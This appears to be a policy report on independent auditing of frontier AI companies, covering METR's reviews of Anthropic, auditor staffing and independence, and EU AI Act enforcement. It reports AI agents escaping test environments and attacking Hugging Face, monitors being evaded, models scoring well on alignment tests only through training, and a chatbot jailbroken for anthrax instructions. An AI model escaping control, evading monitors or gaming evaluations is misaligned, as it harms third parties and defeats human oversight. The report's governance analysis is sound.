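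If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as the models improve. A company that relies on good monitoring for safety can keep using it with a stronger model, at least for a while, but one that relies on its models' limitations has to build new safeguards before those limitations disappear.

Readers of the public risk report also lacked some relevant evidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the report led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR did it under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though Anthropic did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

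### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR had much greater access for its November assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup would matter for oversight because if a company develops new models faster, everyone, including its own safety staff, has less time to examine each one.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. But readers could not check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published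 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

The assessment also showed how a public report can differ from a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

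METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year of work would produce 23.64 months of progress at the old pace, about 11 days less than a doubling would. The public statement was accurate if Anthropic's central estimate was right, but a reader could easily have concluded that the company was well short of doubling its speed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

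The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

This assessment probably comes closer to AAL-2 than anything else METR has published. It drew on extensive non-public data, addressed the company's research as a whole and did not simply accept Anthropic's interpretation. But the assurance levels describe how much confidence an auditor can justify, and METR was in a far better position to judge than its readers. The assessment gave readers who did not already trust METR little new basis for confidence.

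### How much evidence to publish

Anthropic says it withholds some information from the public because publishing it would help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of its computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It described its redactions in November as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

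This last reason is partly about safety, because details of how to speed up AI research could make the whole industry move faster. A company that wanted to protect a commercial advantage would also give this reason. Both motives may be genuine, and an outsider who cannot read the passages cannot tell them apart.

Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably ask for strict security before sharing more confidential information.

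Evaluators mostly accept that they cannot publish everything, but they ask for the right to say what is missing. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact narrowly defined sensitive material, while evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. This would make it harder for a company to hide that it had withheld something.

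Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this is enough. Financial auditors can verify accounts because settled rules define what accounts should contain. AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on such tests. Evaluators therefore rely heavily on judgement, and Cotra argues that the field cannot develop proper standards if that judgement stays opaque.

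METR's November assessment supports Cotra's argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts would be most useful in such cases, but they could not see the evidence.

Cotra's argument is weaker for the flaws METR found in the companies' monitoring. Readers can understand that someone evaded a monitor without being told how, and publishing the method would help people who want to misuse it. For such findings, a short public statement and a later check that the company had fixed the flaw would be enough.

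Evidence about the speed of research is harder to deal with, because the details that support the conclusion are often the ones that would help rivals. A second evaluator could examine the evidence independently, which would at least show whether METR's judgement was unusual. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could read the redacted material without passing it to Anthropic's competitors and, unlike METR, might have the power to act on it.

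## Who has the staff, money and independence to audit

Outside scrutiny depends on people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them. Few such people exist, and the companies can usually pay them more than anyone else can.

### How much work there is

Charnock and colleagues name five frontier developers, and Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Each company may have several models to examine. Anthropic introduced four versions of Claude Mythos between April and November 2026. Developers also have models they never release.

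The law does not yet require many audits. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Under the EU code, developers whose models could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Other audits are voluntary, including the embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic.

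METR has six people at Anthropic. A team of that size at each of the five frontier developers would take 30 people, and teams at all twelve companies with scored frameworks would take 72. Each company would still have only one team evaluating it, with nobody to provide a second opinion.

### Staff and budgets

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has the broadest legal duties. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) gives a total of 71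 for that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined. So about 40 people examine the most advanced models for the whole EU, and they must also handle company correspondence. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

More staff are coming. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports an expansion of 38 people, and Politis says about 40 posts, probably the same ones, should become available during 2027. Eight think tanks want the 36-person team to grow to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts. Figures published by Transformer in 2025 put the office's budget at €46.5 million.

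Britain's AISI is better funded but has no regulatory power. It said in August 2025 that it had about 250 staff, 90 of them technical. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but that figure may count only the technical staff. The article also put government backing at £360 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October.

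CAISSI (formerly CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) is the US Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. That is far less than Britain's £360 million, though the gap is smaller than it looks because the British figure is not an annual budget. The US centre is also part of the administration, which limits its independence from the White House.

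The size of private evaluators' assignments is the best indication of what they can take on. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, while Apollo Research and Transluce have only short pilots at OpenAI. METR's funding includes about $17 million announced in October 2024 by the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded to promote audits. Kahn reports that by January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs. AVERI develops standards and tools and plans some pilot audits, but does not intend to become a regular auditor.

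### Why auditors are scarce

An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand how models work, how intruders break into computer systems and how companies make decisions. Hardly anyone knows all three. Brundage told Kahn that the answer is to build "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities. This would widen the pool of possible auditors, though each team would still need at least one person who knows frontier models well.

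The AI Office can also hire only EU citizens, while AISI can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles. EU hiring is slow, too. Applications for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment 19 months later.

Pay makes recruitment harder still. AI Office job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. AISI pays up to £145,000 for roles below senior leadership. Some people accept lower pay because they believe in the work, and The New York Times found that many AISI employees had turned down multimillion-dollar offers. But an institution that depends on that commitment may struggle to keep its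 staff. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025.

Compute is a small expense for some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on AISI's Zero Energy network cost roughly $2,000 in all, whereas building the network took months of work. Compute becomes a bigger obstacle when auditors need to run a model's weights themselves or retrain a copy. They may then have to use the developer's hardware, which gives the developer some control over the audit.

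Free compute also makes evaluators dependent on developers. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits for using their models. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, so a developer can cheaply become important to an evaluator.

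The need for security clearance also limits who can audit. Evaluators who test for weapons risks may need classified information to judge whether a model's instructions would work. Vetting can take months and is often harder for people who have lived abroad, so it can exclude some foreign specialists AISI could otherwise hire. AISI draws some staff from British intelligence agencies, which helps, but it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

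Auditors also have limited time, because new models come out quickly. In July 2026 the British government disbanded AISI's parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, the equivalent of three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. After a year-long audit, many findings about particular models would likewise be out of date, but conclusions about management or security, which change more slowly, could still be useful.

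### When the audited company pays

More staff would not help if auditors were afraid to upset their clients. In 2000, for example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, whose accounts it audited. More than half of that was for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed Enron's risky accounting and whether to keep the client, noted that fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

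Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Enron's auditor, Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron had also hired many former Andersen employees, including its chief accounting officer, so the auditors were often checking the work of former colleagues. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after years of hiding debts and overstating profits.

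Enron could influence its auditors without bribing them because it was a valuable client, could object to a particular auditor, and could offer others jobs. Illinois's rules on auditors' financial interests address part of this problem, but the AI developer will still choose and pay the auditor, who may hope for another contract the following year.

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can face similar pressure, because it still needs access and a developer can decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report. Evaluators do not necessarily give in to this pressure. METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic, and Anthropic later gave it more access. But an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism, and outsiders would find it hard to notice if it did.

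People also move between oversight and industry. Rishi Sunak created AISI as prime minister and became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that he had made many decisions affecting the AI sector while in office. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced those decisions, but rules on such moves exist because outsiders usually cannot tell whether it did.

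Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, by contrast, sold his early investment in Anthropic after joining the institute. He gave up more money to avoid a conflict of interest than most public officials ever will. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that its value could soon reach $900 billion. Hogarth would not have made the full 225-fold gain, because new investors dilute the stakes of earlier ones.

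### Who controls the test

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that taking part in an evaluation does not make someone an independent evaluator. Their framework, PAAI, asks four questions:

- **Power:** who decides what to test and how, and who controls the compute, data, funding and model access?
- **Access:** on what terms can the evaluator use these resources, and for how long?
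- **Adequacy:** are the resources good enough for the purpose, and does the test suit the place where people will use the system?
- **Independence:** can the evaluator choose what to test, run it, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval?

Power has two parts, which Adan and colleagues call design authority and infrastructure authority. Combining them gives four arrangements:

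| | Evaluator has at least some control of the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator leads the design | Constrained independence, limited mainly by resources | Dependent innovation |
| Others lead the design | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The framework was applied to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Four were extractive collaborations, five were dependent innovation and three had constrained independence. Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. The two projects with high independence, Sunbird AI's speech recognition work in Uganda and the South African project SAfriSenti, controlled both the design and the infrastructure.

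This work did not always take much money. One Sunbird study used only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, and SAfriSenti had no external funding. Researchers in Barcelona analysed ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries on a single consumer graphics card. The hospitals could probably have afforded the card, but they lacked the expertise and authority to run the evaluation.

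Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government AI institutes to check whether poverty alone explained the pattern. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya went from labelling and analysing answers in Kiswahili to designing new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. There is also no record of Canada, a rich country, running one, so national income does not fully explain the division of work. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

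In the third test, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya did not control the scoring tools, so the people best able to spot the errors had little power to correct them.

Adan and colleagues conclude that evaluators who have access without control can remain dependent, that short-term project funding cannot sustain monitoring as models change, and that people in the places where a system is used should help decide what counts as harm. They want every participant in joint tests to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

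The framework acknowledges that its definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence, since an evaluator who cannot run a test does not count as fully independent. It also treats foundation grants as under the evaluator's control, but company credits as only partly so. That seems right while a grant lasts, though the foundation can refuse to renew it.

The framework is also useful for frontier audits. In METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI, the two organizations agreed on the questions in advance, and OpenAI controlled the models and data. Under a strict reading, this is extractive collaboration, the same category as Kenya's work. The label fits badly because METR wrote and published its own conclusions, but even an evaluator with METR's reputation had little control over the infrastructure.

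### Ways to protect independence

Under **pooled funding**, developers pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire auditors, so no developer hires or pays its own auditor directly. At AVERI's planned cost per person, a team of six would cost about $2.8 million a year. That is about 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Real audits would probably cost more than think-tank research. The fund would also need someone trustworthy to run it.

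**Assignment by a regulator** prevents a company from choosing a lenient auditor. Good evidence supports combining it with pooled funding. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories reduced their pollution.

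The result may not fully apply to AI. Pollution inspectors can repeat a measurement with a standard instrument, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure a model's alignment. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to assign. If only three or four organisations can assess a frontier developer, and most already have agreements with it, a regulator will have few to choose from. The regulator also needs enough expertise to match auditors to jobs.

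**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions. After Enron, US law required a company to change auditors if it hired a member of its audit team into a top financial job without a one-year wait. Cooling-off periods make it harder to recruit auditors, because a talented researcher may refuse an audit job that rules out a much better-paid one later. An employer could pay staff during the wait, but a year's full pay after three years of work would raise its salary costs by a third.

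Accreditation would help buyers and regulators recognise competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with endorsements for specialities, and ways to hold accredited auditors accountable. Deciding what to certify is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow systems, before frontier models existed, and that scientific opinion keeps changing. The AI Evaluator Forum has published an early standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as access, time and freedom to interpret results. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it a "bronze standard".

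A strict standard could also exclude the evaluators who most need support. Adan and colleagues compared eight projects involving African evaluators with AEF-1 and found that none documented all of its minimum conditions. They suspect that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A provisional tier would let newer organisations gain experience, as long as readers understood that it justified less confidence.

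An "auditor of auditors" would inspect the auditors' work. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse. The board inspects accounting firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, it found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board chooses riskier audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but investors would not have found these failures on their own.

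Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit like the accounting board to oversee AI auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the board could revoke auditors' accreditation. Brundage adds that the AI board could pay more than the government does. The accounting board's budget was about $400 million in 2025. An AI board would have far fewer firms to inspect, so it could be much smaller, but it would compete with the auditors for the same scarce experts.

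Such a board can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The lists came from board employees who had joined KPMG or hoped to. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Pooled funding with assigned auditors looks like the best place to start, because it has the strongest evidence and addresses the most direct conflict of interest. A full oversight board makes more sense once there are enough auditors to oversee.

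### Whether AI agents can do some of the work

AI agents could ease the staff shortage, and evaluators already use them. They are most reliable when a person can easily check the result. For example, AISI's testers used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. An expert could then read the answer and confirm that the safeguards had failed.

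Judging a large body of evidence is harder. The agents that METR and Redwood Research used to analyse the Hugging Face attack were often unreliable. In the sabotage test by Treutlein and colleagues, the agent alone exposed only one of three saboteurs. A researcher working with it classified every model correctly within two hours. The agent saved a lot of time, but the result depended on the researcher being skilled and not accepting the agent's summary.

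Running more agents in parallel has a limited benefit. In Anthropic's replays of its auditing game, using many agents raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. Four independent attempts at the 13% rate would have a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). Copies of an agent tend to miss the same things, and somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

False alarms also take up staff time. The AI auditor of medical models, for example, reported many problems that did not exist. If an agent flags 200 possible problems and a specialist needs half an hour to check each one, checking them all takes 100 hours. This may still be worthwhile if the alternative is to read everything, but auditors should include those hours when they estimate how much work an audit requires.

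The best agents also come mostly from the companies under audit. An auditor that used Claude to examine Anthropic would depend on Anthropic for its main tool, and Claude might share the blind spots of the model it was examining. The auditor could also have a rival's model read the evidence, but developers may refuse to let confidential records go to a competitor's system. An open-weight model could run on the auditor's own computers, but it might be less capable. For now, agents can help a small team examine more evidence, but the team still needs people who can tell when the agents are wrong.

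## The European Union's power to inspect and fine

Most outsiders who examine frontier models do so at the developer's invitation, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, does not need one. Under the EU AI Act, it can order a company to hand over documents and open its models to inspection, take a model off the European market, and fine a company that refuses. Its AI Office does most of this work. Companies' duties began in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026.

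Until its new powers began, the Commission had to ask developers for access to their models. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic faced continued pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said that once the powers began, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

### Which models the Act covers

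The relevant rules apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform many different tasks. In its guidelines, the Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, audio, images or video, according to the website SAIG.

The Act applies stricter rules to models with "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if more than 10^25 operations were used to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act also sets no minimum revenue, so it can impose serious duties on a developer whose revenue is too low for most of SB 53 to apply.

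The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are located. The law firm Freshfields lists some of the Commission's examples of how to do this, such as offering the model through an API, a chatbot or a mobile app. A US developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market, and Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises developers that want to do this to exclude EU use in their contracts.

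All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though some open-source models are partly exempt. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware from intruders

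The European Commission lists the main risks as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Article 55 gives few details on how to carry out these duties. Those are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and companies may choose to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025.

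*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes several commitments in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing, selling or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. They also promise to send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain how they have used the model, including to build or test other models, and outline how they plan to develop it over the next six months.

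The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. This requirement would probably cover the Hugging Face attack more easily than California's narrower definition does.

A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not lower the maximum fine, and the AI Office can still investigate a signatory whose practices fall short, as the website AI Tech Connect points out.

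Much of the evidence under the Code comes from the company, which is also a weakness of California's disclosure rules. In November 2026, three think tanks and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

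### Questions, then access

A case can start when a business that builds products on a model complains to the Commission about the model's provider, when an employee uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool, or when the Act's scientific panel of independent experts issues a formal alert. The AI Office can also act on its own initiative.

The Commission will usually begin with a request for information. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can fine a developer for refusing such a request, or for deliberately or negligently giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Anthropic's July search for incidents, for example, left out a set of test records and missed a case. If the company had reported that result in reply to a formal request, the Commission could have asked whether the omission was negligent.

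The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* of the Act allows this on two grounds, but the AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives in either case. It may check whether the company is complying with the Act, but only if the company's documents and answers were insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to show that the documents were inadequate.

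Article 92 mentions access through APIs and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, also lets the Commission ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. An evaluator could therefore use probes and steering as well as ordinary tests. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

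The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' questions and train its next model to answer them.

These are better terms than METR had when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. But the regulation deals with access to models and does not mention interviewing engineers or reading staff messages. The Commission can ask for relevant documents, but it has to know enough to ask for the right ones.

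### Who may inspect

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It will probably need to do this often, because it has only about 40 people working on the most advanced models. It can choose the experts from the scientific panel, through an open call or by ordinary public procurement.

The experts must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one under inspection. When assessing independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and maintain adequate information security. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on this basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that they do not meet the criteria.

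Under these rules, the company neither chooses nor pays the evaluator, which addresses the conflicts of interest in private audits. The rules may also exclude some of the best candidates, because METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with developers. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an expert for a recent contract, so the Commission could still appoint experts from these groups. It would have to explain why an evaluator that depends on one developer for access is independent enough to inspect that developer or its rivals.

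The EU may gain more capacity to evaluate models in 2027. In July Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced a call to expand that capacity, particularly in cybersecurity (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

### Findings, reply and correction

The Commission can ask questions and inspect a model before it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings means that the Commission is considering a fine, but does not mean that the company has broken the law.

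If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that a company has broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. A market ban would do little about a dangerous model that the company uses only internally. The Commission can order other interim measures, but the regulation does not specify what they could be.

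Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. Its reply can be up to 50 pages long (around 40,000 words at the regulation's limit of 4,700 characters a page), plus annexes of evidence.

The company also receives the documents on which the findings rely, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but may not share its contents with the company. The company can therefore contest evidence such as a rival's test results without seeing the rival's secrets. The public has no such right of access, and the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets during proceedings, so outsiders may have to rely on its account of the evidence, much as they rely on METR's.

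If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case. It can reopen the case if, for example, the company supplied misleading information or the model's risks changed significantly.

The Commission does not have to wait for a fine to demand corrections. *Article 93* of the Act, also on the European Commission's website, lets it ask a provider to:

- comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data
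- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The Act calls these "requests", but ignoring one can lead to a fine. A company can also offer its own commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

The Commission can use the second power only on the basis of an evaluation under Article 92, not a worrying news report or the company's own documents. The shortage of evaluators therefore limits its power to order corrections as well as its ability to inspect. A voluntary commitment might often be quicker, but the Commission would have to accept the company's proposed solution.

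### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = max(0.03 × turnover, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal when turnover is €500 million, because €15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
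|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover far more. But the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, so most fines should be well below the EU's maximum.

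The maximum fine is also a smaller share of current turnover for fast-growing companies, because it is based on turnover from the previous financial year. If a company's turnover doubles from €10 billion to €20 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, or 1.5% of its current turnover. Losing access to the European market could cost such a company much more than the fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the violation or, if the violation continued, from its end. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court does not count.

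### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer 2026 incidents before they told the public, according to Foo (2026). The Commission did not yet have the power to demand anything.

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests in August. The Commission did not name the companies it had questioned about safety. Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

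In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. Virkkunen had said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

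The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Its experts worried that leading companies had inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. A formal alert from the panel would have given the AI Office a reason to inspect the models, but there is no public sign that the panel issued one.

In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

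On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Two days later, Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, preliminary findings or fine, and there was no public sign that it had used Article 92 to inspect either company's models.

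### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Commission may lack the authority to punish the companies, because the incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that this "very clearly" excludes the incidents. Scannell argued that the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to count an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also supports this view, because it leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

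A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy, but it has little basis in the Act's text. Article 2(8) does not say that the exemption ends when a test goes wrong. It excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to collect data, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the practice environment. The official's reading would also mean that the Commission could punish an escape but could not check beforehand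 whether the environment was secure.

The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on how the companies assessed risk. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and the duty to manage systemic risks covers the model's whole life. Once a company sells a model in the EU, the Commission could therefore ask how well the company managed the risks of testing it. The company would probably cite its pre-release tests as evidence that it complies with the Act, so it would struggle to argue that the Commission may not ask how it ran them.

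This argument works better for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to approved customers, than for the internal OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Models that never go on sale

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still apply to models that companies keep to themselves. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, made a detailed case for this before the incidents:

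1. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use in the EU.
2. An AI agent is a system, because it combines a model with tools and permissions.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that if a company builds its own model into such a system and puts the system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

A model that staff use as an agent could therefore fall under the Act even if no customer sees it. Pistillo adds that a different reading would be strange, since the Act would then cover some weak internal systems but not the most capable internal models.

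The main objection comes from the same recital, which exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes if the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Weil concludes that purely internal models are generally outside the Act. Pistillo's argument also depends on how OpenAI used its prototype. If OpenAI only tested it, the company may never have put it into service. The argument would be much stronger if employees in Europe also used it for everyday work.

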